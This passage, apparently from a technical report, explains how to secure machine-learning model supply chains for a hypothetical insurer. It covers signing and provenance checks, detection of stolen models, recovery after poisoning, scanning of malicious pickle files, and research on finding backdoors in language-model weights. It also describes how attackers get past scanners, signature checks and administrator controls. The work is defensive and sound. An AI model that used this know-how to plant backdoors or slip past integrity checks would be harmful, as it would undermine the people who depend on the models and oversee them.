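Separate identities are easy to create, but maintaining them is tedious because somebody has to update their permissions whenever an application changes. An insurer with separate accounts for 40 models in development, testing and production would have 120 to maintain. People working to a deadline are tempted to fix a permission error by granting access to everything, and some of the broad accounts in the penetration tests may have come about this way.

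If data scientists register 30 model versions a week and each review takes 20 minutes, the second approver spends ten hours a week on reviews. Reviewing only the three versions that go into production takes one hour and protects the systems that matter most, but leaves experimental models open to tampering. That's a reasonable trade if production jobs never build on experimental models.

The strictest controls can change how researchers work. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, developers can't experiment interactively on machines that hold protected weights, and any data transfer above the traffic limit has to be made on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make training across several sites impractical. Such controls would be far too strict for a model that sorts claims, but may make sense for a laboratory whose models a hostile state wants.

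### When the attacker becomes an administrator

Most of these controls are settings that an administrator can change. Someone who takes over the insurer's main cloud administrator account could widen a service identity's permissions, create a second "approver", lift the traffic limit, add their own server to the key service's approved list and turn off the logs. At Hugging Face in July, one stolen credential gave the intruders administrator rights over several clusters.

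Adding more controls therefore helps less than it seems to. Suppose an attacker has to defeat $n$ independent controls and has a probability $a$ of defeating each, but also has a probability $q$ of taking over an account that can disable them all. The chance of success is

$$q + (1-q)\,a^n.$$

With four controls and $a = 20\%$, the second route alone succeeds 0.16% of the time. If $q$ is 2%, the total is about 2.2%. Adding a fifth control lowers the total only to about 2.0%, whereas keeping four controls and halving $q$ lowers it to about 1.2%.

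The insurer could do that by assigning storage, keys and logs to different administrators, giving no single account control over all three, and requiring two people for changes to the controls. Hawkins also recommends that staff have separate administrative accounts that they use only for training systems, with a dedicated system to manage those accounts' passwords.

A few settings can stay in force even if an administrator is hostile. Google lets customers lock a bucket's retention policy so that nobody can shorten it, which preserves the original model files even if the attacker points the registry somewhere else. But if the insurer later finds that one of those models has memorised a customer's medical details, it may have to wait for the retention period to end before it can delete the file.

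## Provenance checks and what they can prove

A retention lock preserves the insurer's original model files, but a server still has to check that the model it is about to load is one of them. Provenance checks do this with digests and signatures. They can show that a file hasn't changed since a known person or program signed it, but not that it was harmless when it was signed.

### From a digest to a signature

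SHA-256, a widely used digest function, reads a file in small blocks and mixes each one into a running value of 256 bits. The value after the last block is the digest, so a 140 GB model and a 66 MB adapter have digests of the same length. Changing a single weight gives a completely different digest, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same digest as the first.

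A digest on its own helps only if the attacker can't replace it. If the registry stores the digest beside the model, an intruder with write access can replace both. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key.

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all of a model's files. For the insurer's claims model, the process would go like this:

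1. The training job computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key and stores the result beside the model.
4. Before loading the model, the serving program checks that the signature is valid and comes from an identity it trusts.
5. The serving program computes the digests again from the files it has, compares them with the manifest and refuses the model if anything differs.

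The serving program has to check that a model's signature comes from the expected signer, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, and that signature will be mathematically valid.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why one signature should cover the whole list. If the insurer signed each file separately, someone could combine signed files from different versions. In Red Hat's worked example, deleting one configuration file from a signed IBM model made verification fail.

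Leaving files out of provenance checks is also risky. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who changes the program and settings around a model's weights without altering the weights themselves. Existing integrity checks rarely cover these text files, although a malicious chat template can do as much damage as altered weights.

### Signing without a long-lived key

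Private keys can leak, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an attacker with a stolen key can sign malicious models.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets signers avoid keeping a long-term signing key. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes. The signer signs the model and discards the key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

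The insurer can search the log for signatures in its name that its staff didn't make, but the log protects it only if someone checks. An insurer that doesn't want to publish its signing events can run a private copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys, since the OpenSSF specification allows both.

Adoption is still patchy. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. By May 2026 the software had reached version 1.1.1, which can also use keys held in hardware devices, according to its package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*.

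NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature on its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, shows that NVIDIA published those files, but doesn't show that they match the ones Meta released.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that signs models automatically during upload, under the uploader's identity on the site. This saves uploaders work, but an attacker who stole an uploader's account would also get a valid signature. Hugging Face has long let uploaders sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but they have done so for fewer than 2% of its models.

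### What an attestation records

A signed manifest shows who vouched for a set of files, but not how they made them. An attestation can record that as well. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement gives the digests of the files it describes, the type of claim and the claim itself. For the insurer's claims model, it might contain the following:

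| Part of the record | Entry for the claims model |
|---|---|
| Files described | Digests of the finished model's files |
| Parent model | Digest of the downloaded base model |
| Training data | Digest of the 5,000 sorted letters |
| Code | Revision of the training script and digest of the container image |
| Maker | Service identity of the training job |

The entry for the parent is a digest, so it identifies exactly one set of files, which may have its own attestation. Following these links produces a family tree of models.

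An attestation is still only a claim, and a data scientist could sign one that names a dataset they never used. CoSAI therefore recommends that organisations decide whose claims to trust before they check signatures.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for making these records harder to fake. Its first build level requires a record of the build process. At level 2, a hosted build service must sign the record, and at level 3 that service must also isolate each job and keep the signing key away from the job's code. Even level 3 doesn't guarantee a complete list of what a job read. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA and Sigstore for machine learning models, but the 2025 OpenSSF specification still left details such as training data for later.

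Outsiders can check some software by rebuilding it and comparing the results, but this rarely works for trained models because two training runs seldom produce identical weights. A company can publish a digest of its dataset and later prove that a particular record was or wasn't in it, without revealing the other records. But the digest doesn't prove that the company trained the model on that dataset.

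An AI bill of materials lists the components of a model or application, such as datasets, parent models and software. It lets the insurer search for every model that used a certain dataset. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposed such lists so that people could trace flaws in a data source to the models built on it. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record a model's lineage, but neither verifies it cryptographically, according to Sharif's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Someone who can edit an unsigned list can remove an entry, so the organisation should sign the list.

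Many models have no record of their provenance. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the others have no base model to name, so the first figure doesn't measure how many owners left one out. The low figure for datasets is harder to excuse, because models without a base model are also trained on data.

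### When the signature covers a different file

Developers usually sign a model's full-precision weights, but many people run a compressed copy made by somebody else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the compressed file exactly. A signature from the file's publisher would not rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest publisher could sign a backdoored file.

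Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from one publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one exactly. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven. One setting was the compression format for each part of the model. The other was whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, a tiny difference that can change the stored weights. In a separate test, fixing the rounding made the output identical on two kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

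The insurer can avoid much of this trouble by compressing signed weights itself, recording the settings and signing the result. An exact rebuild proves that a compressed file is a faithful conversion of the original weights, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who prepared those weights so that compression would activate a backdoor.

### Four attackers and one signature check

Suppose the insurer's training service signs every finished model, and its servers load only models with that service's signature.

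An intruder who can only write to the registry can't get altered files past this check. If they change the weights, the digests no longer match the manifest. If they replace the manifest too, they have to sign it under another identity, which the servers reject. Deleting the signature doesn't work either, as long as the servers refuse unsigned models instead of logging a warning. The intruder can still delete the model and cause an outage.

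If an intruder restores the withdrawn version 3 of the fraud model, it passes the check because its files and signature are genuine. To stop this, the insurer needs a freshness rule. For example, a release service outside the registry could sign a daily statement that gives the current digest for each model, a serial number and an expiry time. Servers would load a model only if its digest matched the one listed for it in an unexpired statement, and would reject any statement with a lower serial number than one they had already seen. If version 8 misbehaved, staff could still return to version 7 by issuing a new statement. The rule would also stop someone from replacing the fraud model with the validly signed claims model.

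Neither rule stops an attacker who controls the training service's signing identity. They can sign a poisoned version 9, which looks like any other new release, so the release service will probably list it as current. Sigstore's short-lived keys don't help, because the attacker can request new ones. Someone who compares the log with the training schedule might notice a signature with no matching job.

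An attacker can also corrupt the training data, the training code or the base model before the training service signs anything. The service then signs a poisoned model, and its attestation may still be accurate. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, and a signature made then can't reveal earlier tampering. But even an early signature doesn't protect against poisoning during training. The attestation becomes useful once someone discovers the poisoning, because it shows which data and base model were used.

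### Checking again at loading

A check after download can't detect later changes to the file. In Hadad's test, an attacker needed less than three seconds to replace an uploaded model, and a downloaded model may sit on a shared disk for months. CoSAI recommends checking the file after download and again immediately before loading it.

A program can still miss a swap made between reads if it reads the file once to compute the digest and again to load it. It's safer to copy the file into memory the program controls, check that copy and load the model from it.

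On a server with 128 virtual processors, computing the digests takes about one second for the Llama 3.1 8B repository (30 GB), nearly three minutes for the 70B repository (263 GB) and 32 minutes for the 405B repository (2.3 TB). The larger models take disproportionately long mainly because their files don't fit in the server's memory, so it has to read from disk. Signing adds less than a second.

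Simpler software can be much slower. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that checking a model with only 1.6 billion parameters can take up to 26 seconds when an ordinary processor works through the file in sequence. They moved the check to the graphics processor, where it runs as the model loads. Their fastest design was usually 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method, although the gain with SHA-256 was at most 30-fold. This check comes too late for a pickle file, because the file's code can run before the weights reach the graphics processor.

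Verification also takes more computation as the number of models grows. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that every fine-tuned or compressed version needs new digests and a new signature. They estimate that checking dozens of large models a day can take hours of processor time.

### Pinning a digest instead of a version

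Requesting version 7 instead of "production" protects the claims application if someone moves the alias. But the registry still maps that number to a set of files, and Hawkins replaced the files behind a registered version. On a public hub, a stranger can even acquire a model's full name.

Engineers can instead pin the model, which means putting its digest in the application's own settings. The application then rejects files with a different digest, even if they come from the registry. Fixing the revision on Hugging Face is similar, because Git computes a revision's identifier from its contents. But an application that doesn't recompute the digests still relies on the server to send the right files.

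Pinning also protects against the withdrawn fraud model and the poisoned version 9, because neither has the pinned digest. The protection lasts only until somebody updates the pin to a bad version, and it doesn't help if the pinned model was already poisoned. The insurer also has to keep the pins where the registry's users can't edit them. Updates take more work, because staff have to change every application that uses the model.

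### Recognising a stolen copy

A thief can delete a signature, so the owner of a stolen model needs evidence from the model itself. A watermark like Mistral's can help, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), making such marks survive later changes is an open problem. Researchers have also developed tests that look for similarities between models other than deliberate marks.

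*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test for cases where the owner has the suspect model's weights. Many of a network's internal units can swap places without changing its answers, so independent training could just as easily have produced them in another order. The test makes reshuffled copies of one model, then measures how similar the original and each copy are to the other model. If the two models were trained independently, the chance that the original is more similar than all of 99 copies is at most 1 in 100. The test confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2.

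A positive result doesn't show who copied whom. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same base will also look related. If a competitor had legally adapted the same open model as the insurer, the insurer would have to show that the competitor's weights were closer to its own than to the base model's.

Often the owner can only send questions to the suspect model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same $T$ short prompts to two models, $f$ and $g$, and calculate how often they choose the same next token:

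$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of prompts with the same next token}}{T}.$$

The test classifies $g$ as derived from $f$ only if their similarity, $\mu$, is significantly higher than $g$'s similarity to each of a set of control models. In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test used 3,000 prompts and found 80% to 90% of the real parent-child pairs. Of the pairs it reported, 90% to 95% were correct. When the testers named the suspected parent in advance, almost all the reported pairs were correct.

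The choice of control models matters a lot. With only four, the share of correct reports on one set of models fell to 55%. With more prompts, the test found more real pairs but also more false ones, because it began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models.

A search for stolen models would probably produce a larger share of false reports than these experiments, where most of the models were derived from another. Suppose the test detects 85% of stolen copies and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If one of 1,000 products contains the insurer's model, the test will flag about ten unrelated products, and about 8% of the flagged products will contain the stolen model. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, and they warn that independent models for the same specialised task can give similar answers. The test compares next tokens, so it wouldn't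 work unchanged on a fraud model that returns only a score.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that similarity scores can mislead. An earlier method compares two models' internal activity on the same inputs and treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated. Yet seven models with no parent-child links scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, even after Tang and colleagues corrected a statistical bias. Their own method compares how the activity changes from layer to layer, and they report that it distinguishes model families more reliably and still works after fine-tuning, compression and merging.

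A match is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove theft. The insurer would have a stronger case if it also had a signed digest of its weights that was logged before the suspect model appeared.

### Rebuilding after poisoning

Lineage records are most valuable when an organisation discovers that a model has been poisoned. Suppose someone altered the insurer's base model on March 10, and the records show these derived models:

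| Model | Made from | Date | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims model | Base model | March 2 | Keep, if its digest still matches its signature |
| Fraud model | Base model | March 15 | Rebuild from a clean base |
| Compressed fraud model | Fraud model | March 16 | Compress the rebuilt fraud model |
| Merged model | Claims and fraud models | March 18 | Merge again with the rebuilt fraud model |
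| Small fraud model | Fraud model's answers | March 20 | Generate new answers and retrain |

Four of these models need rebuilding, but only one comes directly from the base, so a search limited to direct derivatives would miss the other three. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face were of models at least two derivations away from the original.

The claims model predates the attack, so it can't have inherited altered weights. But if the poisoned base could run code, that code might have changed the claims model's files later. The insurer should therefore check those files against the March 2 signature.

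The insurer should first take the affected models out of use and keep copies for investigators. It should also replace stolen credentials and rebuild any compromised machines, or the intruder may poison the replacement models. Staff can then restore a base model with a valid signature from before March 10 and rebuild the models derived from it, starting with the fraud model. They should test and sign the new versions, update the pins and delete old copies from servers. The poisoned versions may still have valid signatures, so the freshness rule must exclude them.

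Recovery is much harder without lineage records. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research finding that links between language models and their components were often implicit and poorly tracked. The insurer could search its training logs, file dates and code for uses of the base model. It could also use the test that Nikolić and colleagues propose for this purpose, but at an 85% detection rate, the test would miss about three of 20 descendants. Comparing weights wouldn't reliably find the small fraud model if its training had begun from different weights. The insurer should therefore treat any model with no known origin as suspect.

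An attacker with write access to the registry may also have changed its records. For example, they could remove the link between the base and the fraud model, or change a poisoned version's date to March 1. Signed attestations and a log outside the registry would expose either change. When Hugging Face investigated its 2026 breach, it had no such independent record for most of the models it hosted.

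If the attacker also controlled the signing identity, the insurer shouldn't trust anything that identity signed after the earliest possible date of the compromise. The attacker could have put a false date in an attestation, but couldn't have inserted an entry earlier in an independent log.

If nobody can tell when the compromise began, the insurer may have to download the base model again, check it against the original publisher's signature and rebuild every derived model. That could take weeks, and rebuilding may be impossible for models whose training data the insurer has deleted.

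## Inspecting model files for malicious code and backdoors

An insurer that doesn't know where a model came from, or has no clean copy to return to, may want to inspect its files for malicious code and for backdoors in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for malicious code. A scanner can read code that runs on loading without executing it, but it won't detect a backdoor in the weights, which is spread over numbers that look like all the others.

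### Forbidden lists, permitted lists and restricted loading

A pickle file names functions for Python to call. The simplest scanners compare those names with a list of forbidden ones, such as the function that runs a system command. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, works mainly this way. No list can include every dangerous function, because Python and its add-on libraries contain a vast number of functions.

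A scanner with a permitted list instead flags anything that isn't known to be safe. This lets fewer attacks through, but it also flags harmless models, because real models use many safe functions that are missing from the list. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *DITTO* that the scanner Fickling permits so little by default that it flagged 99.5% of the harmless files it could open. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a permitted list with a blocked list.

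A restricted loader checks function calls against a permitted list while it opens a model file. It blocks any call that isn't on the list, even if the user has ignored a scanner's warning. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting is the usual example.

### PickleBall and DITTO

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a restricted loader that makes separate lists of permitted operations for each kind of model. Someone loading a model normally knows which software library it belongs to. PickleBall analyses that library's source code to determine what is needed to rebuild such a model, then lists what a file may import and what it may call. For the 16 libraries tested, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 entries and the call lists had 61 to 64.

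When a file refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if code tries to use it. This lets more harmless models load, because many files contain unneeded records left over from training.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files in the test and refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's loader also blocked all 84, but refused 95 harmless files. Of PickleBall's 51 refusals, 44 were YOLO models, which recognise objects in images. Excluding all YOLO models, it refused only seven of 189 harmless files, or 3.7%, so it would probably refuse a much smaller share of harmless files at an insurer that mostly uses text models. The insurer would still have some work to do, because Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

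DITTO is a scanner and tries to judge what a function is being used for. A function called `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can misuse it, but YOLO models use it to rebuild themselves. DITTO works in four steps:

1. The normal loading software finds the pickle data in the file, so DITTO examines the same instructions that a real load would run.
2. DITTO simulates those instructions and records the risky ones without carrying them out.
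3. It discards the steps that have no connection with anything risky, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. A language model reads what is left and decides whether it looks like ordinary rebuilding or an attack.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It caught all 92 and averaged seven false alarms over three runs. It took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took a quarter of a second or less.

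| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, PickleBall test | Harmless files flagged or refused, PickleBall test | Malicious files missed, DITTO test | Harmless files flagged, DITTO test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | – | – | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | – | – | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| PyTorch's loader | Restricted loading | 0% | 37.7% | – | – |
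| PickleBall | Restricted loading, one list per kind of model | 0% | 20.2% | – | – |
| DITTO | Simulation and a language model | – | – | 0% | 0.7% |

The DITTO test's percentages leave out files that a scanner couldn't open. This makes ModelScan look better than it should, because it couldn't open about a fifth of the files. Qin and colleagues also found that one of PickleBall's 84 "malicious" files was harmless, so blocking it was a false alarm.

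DITTO's score depends heavily on the language model it uses. The table shows its results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An organisation that changes the language model should therefore repeat the test.

The perfect detection rates apply to attacks that the testers already knew about. Kellas and colleagues made two models that got past two leading scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) found gaps in ten scanners, four model hubs and PyTorch's restricted loader, which had blocked everything in the PickleBall test. A clean scan is weaker evidence of safety when an intruder can test a file on the same scanner before uploading it.

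### What safetensors leaves open

If the insurer accepts only safetensors files for weights, it no longer has to judge pickle instructions. New models are moving in that direction. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. The earlier figure of 44.9% included older repositories, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. However, Kellas and colleagues note that owners often keep an old pickle file beside the safetensors version, and that some people who fine-tune a safetensors model add a pickle file of training settings.

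The Python files in a repository remain a risk. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described flaws in the Diffusers library that let such files run without the user's permission. Developers install the library about 200,000 times a day.

According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), a public record of one of the flaws, the cause was that Diffusers checked for permission in the step that downloads a model but loaded the code in a later step. Loading a model without the download step therefore skipped the check. This could happen when the model was already on the local disk, which is how many organisations load models from an internal repository. Keeping the weights in safetensors would not have helped, because the attacker's code was in a separate file.

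*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws with severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10. Hugging Face fixed them on May 1 in Diffusers version 0.38.0, which makes the check when the code is loaded. Older versions still have the flaws, and a scanner that examines only model files wouldn't detect them.

### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

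None of these tools looks for backdoors in weights. Ordinary tests of the model's behaviour are also very unlikely to find a backdoor, because they would have to include its trigger. If the trigger is a reference code of eight letters and digits, there are $36^8$ possible codes, or about 2.8 trillion. If the insurer tests the claims model on a million letters with random codes, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is about one in 2.8 million.

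If the model makes no serious mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen letters, the insurer can be 95% confident that it makes them on fewer than about 0.03% of letters like those. This estimate doesn't cover an attack, because the attacker would deliberately send a letter with the code in it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) report results for about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Average scores on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of those of clean models trained in the same way. Scores on one of the four, a truthfulness test called TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10% for some backdoors, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using it as a warning sign. This seems hard to do in practice, because the score rose for some kinds of backdoor and fell for others, and the insurer wouldn't have a clean version of the suspect model for comparison.

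### Searching for an unknown trigger

A search for a backdoor can start with only the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each answer back to the model as its next prompt, which made the text drift towards whatever the model had seen in fine-tuning. They tested six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 ordinary starting prompts for each, and found backdoors in five.

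Only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to a detection. If each prompt had independently had that chance, 20 prompts would have found a backdoor about 98.6% of the time. The method failed completely on one model, which suggests that some backdoors resist it however often the tester tries. Of the method's alarms, 92% were correct, but all six models had backdoors. That percentage would be much lower in a repository where nearly every model is clean.

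A defender who has the model's files can search for a backdoor's trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on models memorising the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate 510 different continuations. It collects strings that recur in them, looks for ones that change the model's internal activity in the way a trigger does, and then tests the ten best candidates. The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor.

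The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse than reported in their original papers. On 12 models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the Microsoft scanner found 83% of the backdoors, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. ICLScan also requires prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, and BAIT detects only backdoors that produce a fixed output.

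Nearly all these tests used a fixed trigger phrase, and triggers defined by meaning are much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This suggests that the scanner's first step may yield little for such triggers, although the test didn't cover the whole scanner. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

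Knowing what harm to look for does help find short triggers. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments, one at a time, to around 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the candidate list themselves, and a real defender's list might not include it. Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger, so ranking first was not evidence that a candidate was the real trigger.

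### Comparing a suspect model with its base

After a break-in at an internal registry, the defender may have an earlier version of the same model to compare with the current one. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared backdoored models with their base model and translated the differences into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Their best method, which compares weights, ranked a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

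Those 12 settings cover only five backdoors, all in versions of one model with 4 billion parameters, and half of the settings are variants designed to avoid detection. The researchers also knew which word to look for, whereas the insurer would have to read the lists and decide what looks odd. No method worked against both of the main kinds of disguise they tried. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, so no detector can catch every backdoor.

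One method looks for a backdoor's trigger instead of the behaviour it causes, and it often ranked the real trigger first or second. But it ranked the same word just as high in a control model that had seen the word in training and learned to respond normally. A high rank can therefore be a false alarm, because it shows only that the model has learned to recognise the word.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also searches the weights for triggers, without running the suspect model. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it was less reliable when the attacker had trained the model to hide the trigger from it.

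Comparing a suspicious version 8 with a trusted version 7 could help the insurer examine it, but only if version 7 is clean. If an attacker poisoned the base model before anyone fine-tuned it, both versions contain the backdoor, and comparing them may reveal nothing unusual.

### When most alarms are false

Malicious files are rare, so scanners have the same problem with false alarms as the search for stolen models. Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious, which is close to the rate of about 130 per million that Zhao and colleagues found on Hugging Face. The scanner catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For a million files, the results are:

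| | Files | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

There are about 105 false alarms for each real one, so a flagged file has less than a 1% chance of being malicious. At 20 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 35 hours on false alarms for every malicious file they find. DITTO's much better results would still mean about 70 false alarms for each real one. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading alarms.

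Among 8,859 recent pickle files from popular repositories with a valid Hugging Face scan result, 21 had the label "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

A second scanner would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Alarms from two such scanners, each as accurate as the one in the example, would raise the chance that a file is malicious to about 47%. But scanners with similar lists make similar mistakes. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21 of those harmless files.

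### After a breach

The calculation changes once the insurer knows that somebody has broken into its registry. An alarm multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by the same factor as before:

$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01}.$$

The break-in changes the odds that a model has been tampered with, even before the scanner raises an alarm. Suppose the intruder replaced ten of the registry's 200 models. The odds for any one model are then 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 9,999, and an alarm raises them to 5 to 1. A warning that would almost certainly have been false a week earlier now has an 83% chance of being real, even though the scanner is the same. Staff who have learned to dismiss these warnings need to be told that they are now much more likely to be real.

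Clean results also become less reassuring. With ten malicious files in the registry, a scanner that catches 95% has a 40% chance of missing at least one, and one miss may be enough for the intruder to get back in. If the intruder planted ten backdoors in weights instead, a detector that found 36 of every 41 would have about a 73% chance of missing at least one. That chance could be higher, because an intruder can choose a kind of backdoor that the detector is bad at finding. Scans can help investigators decide which models to examine first, but a clean scan isn't enough reason to put a model back into use if the insurer can restore a version from before the break-in.
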